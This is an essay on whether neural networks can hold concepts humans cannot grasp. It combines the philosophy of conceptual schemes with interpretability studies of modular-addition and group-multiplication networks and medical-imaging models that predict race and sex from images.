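Children come to share adults' concepts, but a further question is whether some concepts are beyond all humans. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that this idea makes less sense than it seems to. He treated a way of conceiving the world as a language, so a wholly alien one would be a language we could never translate. But we recognise noises as speech by working out what the speakers mean, believe and want. If every attempt at this failed, we would have no reason to think the noises were a language.

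Davidson replied to the suggestion that the creatures might be saying many true things we can't translate by arguing that we have no understanding of truth in another language apart from translation. An English speaker knows what would make "Schnee ist weiß" true because she can say in English that it is true if and only if snow is white.

He thought that partial failures of translation were less dramatic than they sound. Suppose a companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. The companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for both kinds of boat, and we can decide which only by assuming that most of what the companion says is true. We need that background of agreement to identify any particular difference, and once we have it, we can often treat a difference in concepts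 as a difference of opinion.

Davidson noted that the historian Thomas Kuhn called older scientific theories incommensurable with later ones, yet explained the older ones very well in modern English. In the 1980s Kuhn answered that a historian who explains "phlogiston" is teaching readers part of an old chemical language, not translating it into words they already have. If he was right, people may be able to learn a concept that can't be translated into their own language.

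In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk about many things, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. Nagel imagined a world in which everyone was like this. One inhabitant might suspect that there were truths his kind could never grasp, and he would be right, although nobody in his world could explain what those truths were. Nagel saw no reason why we could not be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind. We can refer to what we cannot conceive of by using very general ideas, such as *everything there is*.

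Davidson could point out that we recognise these people as speakers because we can translate what they say. They could recognise us as speakers too, since they could translate what we say about dogs and the weather. This overlap is enough for Davidson's argument, even though our physics would still be beyond them. Davidson gave good reasons to doubt that a language could be completely alien, but a language that we mostly understand could still contain a concept we can't reach. Nagel's example helps us make sense of this possibility, but it doesn't show that any such concepts exist.

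### Closed minds and extended ones

Colin McGinn argued that there are concepts people can never gain. In 1989 he defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Dogs, for example, are closed to prime numbers. McGinn thought that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. He thought this method could not reveal how conscious experience arises from the brain, so the link between them will always baffle us even though it is perfectly natural. Fodor took a similar view of minds in general, writing in 1983 that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

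Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, object that this conflates two kinds of limit. People might be unable to represent some part of the world accurately at all, or they might have an accurate theory of it that they cannot grasp intuitively. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. But a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, and anyone who sees why the number doubles can work out that a tesseract has 16. Physicists likewise predict quantum experiments with great accuracy while finding the theory bewildering. McGinn relied partly on the confusion people feel when they think about the mind and the brain, which Boudry and colleagues consider very weak evidence that no correct theory is available.

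Boudry and colleagues also object that McGinn considered only a single, unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that turn it into something they can see. Writing, mathematics, computers and other people extend thought in a similar way. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though they say that the scientific community does. People can keep combining such aids in new ways, so Boudry and colleagues think anyone who calls a problem permanently insoluble must show that no combination could bring us closer to a solution. They think science is more likely to slow down gradually, as each advance takes more resources than the last, than to stop abruptly.

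Relying on computers and other people works better for representing the world than for understanding it. A computer may predict the climate for someone who has no idea why the prediction comes out as it does, and an explanation that a thousand people understand between them does little for a reader who is still puzzled. But Boudry and colleagues set a high standard for grasping a theory, close to effortless visualisation. Someone who can work out the corners of a tesseract by reasoning understands a good deal about it, even if she can't picture it. To meet de Regt's test of intelligibility, she only needs to be able to tell roughly what follows.

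The physicist David Deutsch went further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calling people universal explainers. A universal computer can carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argued that human brains are universal in this way, and that understanding something is a kind of computation. On this view, a superior mind could be faster than ours or hold more at once, but we could build machines to make up the difference. He also likened believing in a realm that human reason can never explain to believing in the supernatural. Rule and Piantadosi likewise think that human minds can in principle express every computation, and therefore every concept, if concepts are computations.

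Nagel's nine-year-olds are a problem for this argument. Many of them could follow the simple rules of a universal computer with pencil and paper, and with enough paper they could carry out every step of a calculation in relativity, but by hypothesis they would not understand it. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean something stronger, since people can also devise and analyse computations. But that ability comes in degrees, and the dispute is about how far it extends in the most capable people. Universality also assumes unlimited time and memory. If a concept depended on a chain of ten million others, each named and learned in turn, it would be learnable in principle, but no one would live long enough to learn it.

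Fodor's argument therefore doesn't establish the permanent limit that would make premise 2 alarming. The limit he left in place is on what human beings could ever think, so the conclusion now depends on there being a concept people can't reach. Such a concept may exist, and neither McGinn nor Deutsch has a general argument that settles whether one does. A trained network's weights already represent it exactly, so the difficulty would lie only in understanding it. Someone has to try to learn a particular concept in the network to find out whether it is unreachable or just takes a lot of work.

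## A network that adds numbers by rotation

The easiest place to try to learn a network's concepts is a task people already understand completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose addition modulo 113, a prime number. In this kind of addition, the numbers go round like the hours on a clock, as Jan's number words did. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113.

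The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, but it had only one layer and a little over 200,000 weights when language models already had billions. It is still a useful case because Nanda and colleagues explained nearly everything it did.

The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but still got most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The network had evidently found a general method that nobody had given it.

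### Turning numbers into angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Let p be the modulus, and let the frequency k be a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. The method has four steps.

1. Turn a into the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and do the same for b.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum. With w short for 2πk/p, the school identities are cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
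3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which another identity supplies from the values in step 2. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the candidate with the highest total.

Take a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, and add 5 and 4. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart. Step 1 turns 5 into (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 into (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 then gives

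cosine: (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine: (−0.97 × −0.90) + (−0.22 × −0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the cosine and sine for the number 2. The table shows the scores from step 3 for three frequencies, and their totals.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
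| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but with k = 1 alone its neighbours score only a little lower. On a clock with 113 hours the gap is much smaller. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, which a little noise could push above the right answer. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding its scores at the two frequencies leaves it far below the right answer.

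### Checking the explanation

The network could have used any of 56 frequencies. In the layer that looks up the two numbers, only six had noticeable strength, and the later layers used five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The network scores every candidate answer for every pair of numbers, about 1.4 million scores in all, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency also accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

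Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the scores and measured the loss, which is higher when the network does worse. Removing any of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. This is better evidence than a good fit, because it suggests that what the explanation left out was mostly noise. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same method with other sets of three or four frequencies.

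The explanation also accounts for the grokking. The angle-based method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network did well on new pairs. The sudden improvement came when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

Nobody designed this method, and people don't add on a clock this way. They add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. But sines, cosines and the addition identities are part of school mathematics, and someone who has forgotten them can learn the whole method in an afternoon. So a network can learn a method that no one foresaw but that involves only concepts specialists have. A strange method is therefore not enough to support premise 3, which requires a strange concept.

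*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) found the same method in a network of a different design, and confirmed by altering the network's weights that accuracy depends on the frequencies. But the choice of task limits how far these findings generalise. The paper says that researchers study such tasks because they have a good idea beforehand of what a good solution looks like. They are more likely to recognise a network's method if it belongs to mathematics they already know.

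### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and found that many of them don't add angles the way Nanda and colleagues described. They called adding angles the Clock method. Another method, which they called the Pizza, also starts by placing the numbers on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them.

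On the seven-hour clock, the pairs 5 and 4, 6 and 3, 0 and 2, and 1 and 1 all have the answer 2. If you draw the point halfway between the two numbers in each pair, all these points lie on one straight line through the centre of the circle. Every answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is closest to, much as one might ask which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The scores for the two methods are nearly the same:

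Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. With k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 gets a Pizza score of 0.90, but the right answer to 6 + 3 gets 0.22. This is because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their halfway point is close to the centre, where all the lines cross. A second circle helps because, with k = 2, the right answer to 6 + 3 gets 0.90. In one of the real Pizza networks, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles together did so for 91.4%.

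Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time and tested which formula fitted. In the network they took to be a Pizza, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also nudged each of the two input numbers slightly and compared the effects. In a Pizza network the effects should be the same, because only the average of the numbers matters. They were 99% similar in the Pizza network and 33% similar in the Clock network.

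A network's design influences which method it learns. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, and a transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which lets one input control how much of another gets through. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues weakened attention, networks switched abruptly from the Clock to the Pizza.

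Both kinds of network give the right answers, so someone who assumes that a Pizza network is a Clock will predict its answers correctly but be wrong about how it gets them. This is the same mistake as saying that a machine adds up eight sevens when it actually halves and doubles. It is easier to make here because both networks contain the circle, and anyone who has read about the Clock will recognise it.

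By a fairly strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or on a twisting curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these for future study, so people could explain a smaller fraction of the networks than the neatness of the Clock suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of one more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem is an ancient result about recovering a number from its remainders after several different divisions. Similarly, each frequency gives the network partial information about the answer, and the frequencies together single out one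 answer.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition, like everything else, from text, and nobody programs them to do it by rotation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which each have between six and eight billion weights, on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right.

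Kantamneni and Tegmark found that each model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles. The line records roughly how big the number is. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the first distinguishes odd from even and the third gives the last digit. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a helix. It takes nine numbers to describe. In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for the two numbers being added to the end of the question. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer.

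To test this, they gave GPT-J one sum, replaced its activation for the first number with helix values for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. At the most effective layer, it rose by 7.21 on average. Copying the entire activation, which contains several thousand numbers, raised it by 8.34, so the nine helix values produced most of the full effect. A general-purpose statistical summary, also made of nine numbers, raised it by 6.13.

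The helix fits other tasks less well than addition. It did worse than the statistical summary when the model had to divide by 5 and round down, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the models may also represent numbers in ways the helix misses. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues gave a rival account, arguing that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than with a single method. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 could be carrying out one of these rules and also responding to a position on the circle for last digits. Even if the helix is right, it doesn't yet explain why GPT-J gets a fifth of its sums wrong.

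### Two explanations of a shuffle

A single formula was enough to tell the right explanation from the wrong one for Clocks and Pizzas. Researchers found it much harder to agree on explanations of networks that learned a more general kind of arithmetic.

The turns of a clock hand form what mathematicians call a group. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. One operation changes nothing, and each has an opposite that undoes it. The ways of shuffling five cards form a group with 120 members. The order of shuffles matters. Starting from A B C, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives B C A, but the reverse order gives C A B.

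Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. They explained these networks with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that represents each operation with a matrix, a square grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For a clock, each matrix contains the cosine and sine of an angle, and multiplying two of them applies the addition identities. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two shuffles and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the shuffle that undoes the candidate, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when the candidate is right. For a clock, the total is twice the cosine score that Nanda and colleagues had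 found, so the method they described is a special case of this one.

Chughtai and colleagues credit the idea to a conversation at a party with two people who saw that representation theory might apply. They had good evidence that it did. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and they could recover the matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly from the network's activations. Removing the more important set from the activations made the network do worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups, though networks trained on the same group often used different sets of matrices.

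Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. Some shuffles of five cards leave the card in the fifth place where it is. Doing two of these in a row also leaves it there, so these shuffles form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the group of all shuffles. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same shuffle gives a coset, such as all the shuffles that move the card in the fifth place to the first. The cosets of a subgroup divide the whole group into sets of equal size.

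Stander and colleagues found that neurons respond to cosets. For example, one neuron helps detect whether two shuffles together move a card from fifth place to first. They do so only if the first shuffle sends the card to the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to the front. The neuron assigns the five places the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the first shuffle, and 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the second, and adds the two numbers it gets. The sum is zero if the two places are the same (for the second place, −2 + 2 = 0) and nonzero otherwise. With enough neurons like this, the network can find where every card ends up.

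In 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six, more than 99% of neurons showed some sign of sorting shuffles by coset. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also replaced the function that sets a neuron's negative totals to zero with one that drops the minus sign. This change would help a neuron that has to distinguish zero from everything else, and the loss fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. They argued that representation theory gives no reason to expect this improvement.

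The matrices could have fitted so well even if the network wasn't multiplying them. For the set of matrices that these networks used most, the diagonal total for a shuffle is exactly one less than the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place. Chughtai and colleagues' score for a candidate therefore depends on how many cards it puts in the same places as the right answer. A network that checks places one at a time and counts the matches will produce the same ranking. Stander and colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their own explanation just as well.

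This kind of error is harder to notice than the one in the argument from premises 1 to 3, where a reader knows she lacks a concept. The researchers already knew representation theory, and their explanation based on it could still be wrong about how the network computed its scores, even though it predicted those scores and passed several tests of the network's internals.

### Proving how often a network is right

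Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that each side had noticed part of a larger structure. This structure is easier to picture with four cards than with five. Each card labels one corner of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Every shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way, and a matrix describes each of these movements, as representation theory requires. The shuffles that leave a particular corner in place form a subgroup, and the cosets sort shuffles by where that corner goes. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has neurons for each pair of corners, and their combined output is highest for the right answer.

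This explained why networks trained on five cards learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, a puzzle Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The matrices in the first set move 5 points around, which takes at least 25 neurons, while those in the second move 10 points, which takes at least 100.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of an explanation, using it to prove how often the network is right. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would establish the network's accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but a correct explanation should provide a shortcut. Their program first builds an ideal network that works as the explanation describes, and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the gap is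 larger than this difference, the real network must be right. A bad explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because a poor match between the two networks only lowers the accuracy that the program can prove.

They applied this to 100 networks trained on five cards, all of which had perfect accuracy. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for each network. Their own explanation gave an average minimum of 50.4%, in about a third of the time it took to try every pair. The minimum was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. They could not get a useful guarantee from representation theory either, because Chughtai and colleagues had not specified how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

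A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation contains real discoveries, and that they may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a proof. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and got similar results. So the success of those interventions was only weak support for the explanation, although their failure could have counted against it. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, but so far it is practical only for very small networks.

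Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. For many of the rest, they could identify where their explanation failed. In some, a quantity that should have been the same for every neuron in a group varied. These networks also had higher losses, as if training had stopped at a worse solution. Others had no neurons for certain pairs of points, and they suspect that these networks approximate a sum the way calculus students approximate an area. They have not confirmed this, but the suspected method is again an idea that mathematicians already have.

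## Medical images with signals no one could name

Networks can infer facts about patients from some medical images in which doctors can't see those facts, and nobody can say what the networks are responding to. Researchers studying modular addition could compare each network's method with mathematics they already knew, but researchers studying these images have no such reference. These cases look like good evidence for premise 3.

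### Race in X-rays

Most radiologists believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image classifiers to do it. Their three main collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University) hold about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients. They used patients' self-reported race as the correct answer and studied only Asian, Black and White patients.

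They measured performance by the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a collection they had not trained on. Other networks reached 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.92 on X-rays of the neck, 0.91 on X-rays of the hand and 0.81 on mammograms.

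Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, so the networks must be detecting physical or technical differences that correlate with how people identify themselves. Everyone already has the concept of race that the networks predict, but people lack a concept of the cue the networks use to predict it.

Gichoya and colleagues tested each possible cue by trying to predict race from it alone and by checking whether the networks could still predict race from images in which the cue could not help much.

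| Possible cue | AUC from the cue alone | AUC from images with the cue controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Body build (body-mass index) | 0.52–0.55 | 0.92–0.99 among patients of similar build |
| Disease | 0.52–0.61 | 0.94 among patients with no disease finding |
| Breast density | 0.54, or 0.61 with age | not tested |
| Bone density | not tested | 0.94–0.96 after clipping the brightest areas |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | not tested |

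One result is more consistent with disease contributing to the signal. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, but balancing data usually means discarding images, which would also lower the AUC. The bone test also has a weakness, because clipping bright areas may leave some bone visible.

The researchers then degraded the images. Shrinking them made little difference down to 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks still beat chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The researchers also filtered the images by frequency. Removing fine detail and keeping broad areas of light and dark seriously reduced performance only at settings that left the picture badly blurred. Networks trained on images with only the fine detail still did well even when the radiologists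 on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

The signal was also spread across the image. Gichoya and colleagues divided X-rays into nine squares and found that a network could usually do almost as well with one square as with the whole picture. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine also did well. The team could not isolate any one feature that explained the results, but they allowed that several together might be partly responsible. They also pointed to an earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays from one institution, in which the AUC was only 0.66.

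Other researchers had found that chest X-ray models wrongly label Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. One proposed remedy is to remove information about race from what the model uses, but this is difficult when engineers can't find the signal that carries it.

### Sex in photographs of the eye

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists, who look at such photographs every day, had not known this was possible. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reached an AUC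 of 0.93, though their network was less accurate on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got 0.80 from photographs of a mixed population of eye patients, and 0.90 from scans that also record the retina's depth. The signal has been found repeatedly, but its strength depends on the patients and the kind of image.

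The first attempts to find the cue used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. According to Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021), these maps pointed tentatively to the blood vessels, the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps show only where to look, so a doctor who learns that the optic disc matters still doesn't know whether the cue is its shape, its colour or something else. Ilanchezian and colleagues used a network that scores small patches separately and averages the scores. It predicted sex about as well as a standard network, so the evidence can come from many local details.

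Generated counterfactual images can show more. A second network alters an image until the classifier's output changes, while keeping the rest as similar as it can, and people compare the two versions. In 2024 Oran Lang and colleagues at Google applied this method to classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Experts recognised some of the changes as known medical signs and others as by-products of how the data were produced. Some looked new but biologically plausible. However, the generator may change several things at once, and viewers can miss a change spread thinly over the whole image.

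In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to recognise sex from retinal photographs. They studied visualisations of what affected its answers, formed 14 hypotheses about vessels and the optic disc, and tested them by measurement. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of the nine held up again on another. In men's eyes, the vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

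Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance and no better than 31 people with no expertise. Training improved the ophthalmologists' scores by 2.63 standard deviations. This is very large compared with the differences between individuals, but it does not mean that they came close to the network's accuracy. They had still learned to see part of what they had been missing, and everything they learned to see could be described in ordinary anatomical terms.

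*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a statistical model that judged sex from retinal photographs using only measures ophthalmologists already knew, such as the paths of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. Its AUC for young adults was 0.78, well above chance but well below the 0.97 reached by a neural network. In August 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* still said that ophthalmologists could not tell sex from these photographs better than chance, though its main purpose was to use a trained network to look for differences in how diabetes damages men's and women's eyes. Researchers therefore know several of the cues, but have not shown that these account for all of the best networks' accuracy.

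### Tumour cells beside fat

Pathologists have had more success with colorectal cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used 27,300 microscope slides from 3,652 cases to train a network to predict which patients would die of the disease. The network predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 on two further sets of patients, and improved on predictions made from nine features that doctors already record. Known features such as the tumour's stage and grade accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores, so most of what it used was unexplained.

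To find the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues used a second network, which measures how alike two pictures look. It turned each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and a program grouped patches with similar lists into clusters. Together, the amounts of each cluster on a patient's slides accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores. The cluster most closely associated with high risk showed clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. People who had seen examples could identify such patches with 87% to 95.5% accuracy. The researchers called this pattern the tumour adipose feature, or TAF.

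In 2023 Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues tested whether pathologists could use the tumor adipose feature (TAF). The pathologists learned the pattern from patches the computer had selected, then recorded whether it was absent, present in one place, present in several or widespread on slides from 258 patients in Italy. Two pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether it was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Patients with widespread TAF died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it, after adjusting for the stage of the cancer.

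Pathologists in Augsburg had meanwhile described a very similar sign without help from a network: tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells, with none of the usual reaction in the tissue between them. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of work in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. So people could have found the concept without a network, and some were already close. In the terms of premise 2, it is nearly composable, since "tumour cells beside fat" contains no new word, though pathologists needed examples to apply it consistently.

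Some clusters will be harder to describe. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used similar clusters to predict whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The most informative cluster combined inflamed tissue and fat, but the paper warns that the patches in a cluster may vary so much that no precise definition fits them all.

It is also uncertain whether the survival network itself uses TAF. The clusters came from a different network, and they fit the survival network's scores but are not part of its computation. Similarly, matrices fitted the card-shuffling networks' scores well, even though those networks may never have multiplied matrices. TAF may therefore be an unfaithful explanation of the network, but it is still useful to pathologists, who want to know which patients are in danger.

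### Understanding the network or the disease

The philosopher Florian Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that scientists may lack the concepts to explain a network's successful prediction. Engineers use the name Clever Hans for networks that rely on accidents of their training data, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer for clues. Boge worries instead about networks that rely on features that predict well on new data but that no scientist has a concept for. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem.

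Boge thinks that networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts in the full sense. These are internal patterns that work like concepts in some tasks and fail in others. For example, some units in a network that generated pictures of bedrooms produced greyish-violet smudges alongside the beds. A person with the concept of a bed would not connect it with smudges. If a concept is only a way of sorting, many of these proxies would count as concepts, but Boge's worry is the same on either definition.

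Most of Boge's examples come from physics. One network learned to compress data about a pendulum into three internal numbers and predict its motion from them. One number tracked the damping and another the spring constant, while the third did almost nothing. Researchers recognised these quantities because they knew the pendulum's equation and could plot each number against its terms. Boge points out that they would not know what to plot the numbers against in a field whose equations nobody has written yet. He thinks this problem could easily arise, but doesn't claim that it must. TAF was briefly a small example in medicine, because researchers had found a useful cluster but had no name for it. A few years of work resolved the problem.

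In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that a model can help people understand something in the world even if they don't know how the model works, as long as they have evidence connecting the model to that thing. She sees the difficulty as a lack of such evidence, which she calls link uncertainty.

Sullivan compares three equally opaque networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts many diseases from hospital records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it gives less insight into why people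 fall ill. The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its designers thought it supported a theory about hormones before birth, but it also responded to grooming and poses. Sullivan thinks it gives almost no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. Since the three networks are equally opaque, the difference in understanding must come from the evidence connecting what each network detects with what it predicts.

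The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence matters, but opacity can still do harm. Dermatologists knew what to look for in moles before anyone built the network. The team that studied race in X-rays had no such starting point, and it is hard to collect evidence linking a model to a phenomenon when nobody knows what the phenomenon is. In later work, Sullivan says the important question is which high-level features a model relies on, and Gichoya and colleagues could not find those features. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions another part of the argument, Sullivan's comparison of networks with the toy models that scientists use to explore possibilities. Jensen classes networks with phenomenological models, which capture regularities in data without describing what produces them.

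Sullivan also addresses a different question from premises 1 to 3, which are about understanding the network itself. She asks whether people can use a network to understand cancer, and accepts that opacity can prevent them from understanding the network. TAF helps people understand the disease more than it helps them understand the network, while Boge's problem affects their understanding of both.

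### Why a missing name proves little

People often recognise things they can't describe. For example, almost everyone can tell men's faces from women's, but few can say how. So radiologists' failure to see the cue for race in X-rays is stronger evidence that people can't learn to see it than their inability to name it. Even that failure is weak evidence, because they have never practised. In a fair test, they would judge thousands of X-rays and learn the patient's race after each one. None of the experiments by Gichoya and colleagues did this. The ophthalmologists in the retinal study also did no better than chance until someone taught them what to look for.

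The cue may also be a sum of many faint but ordinary differences. Suppose that each difference follows a bell curve within each of two groups, that the groups' averages are d standard deviations apart, and that the differences are independent. Adding up n of them gives

AUC = Φ(d√n / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d is 0.36, one difference alone gives an AUC of 0.60, which nobody would notice in the clinic. (The average heights of men and women are nearly two standard deviations apart.) Fifty-five such differences together give 0.97. This means that a long list of failed candidates, each with an AUC of around 0.55 or 0.60, does not rule out an explanation made entirely of candidates like them.

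The simplest version of this idea does not fit the results for race. If 55 independent cues were spread evenly over a chest X-ray, each of the nine squares would contain about six, and the AUC from one square would be about 0.73. But Gichoya and colleagues found that one square was usually almost as good as the whole image. The network must therefore be able to get most of its evidence from almost any part of the image, as it could if the cues were in the texture of the tissue or in how the machine had processed the image.

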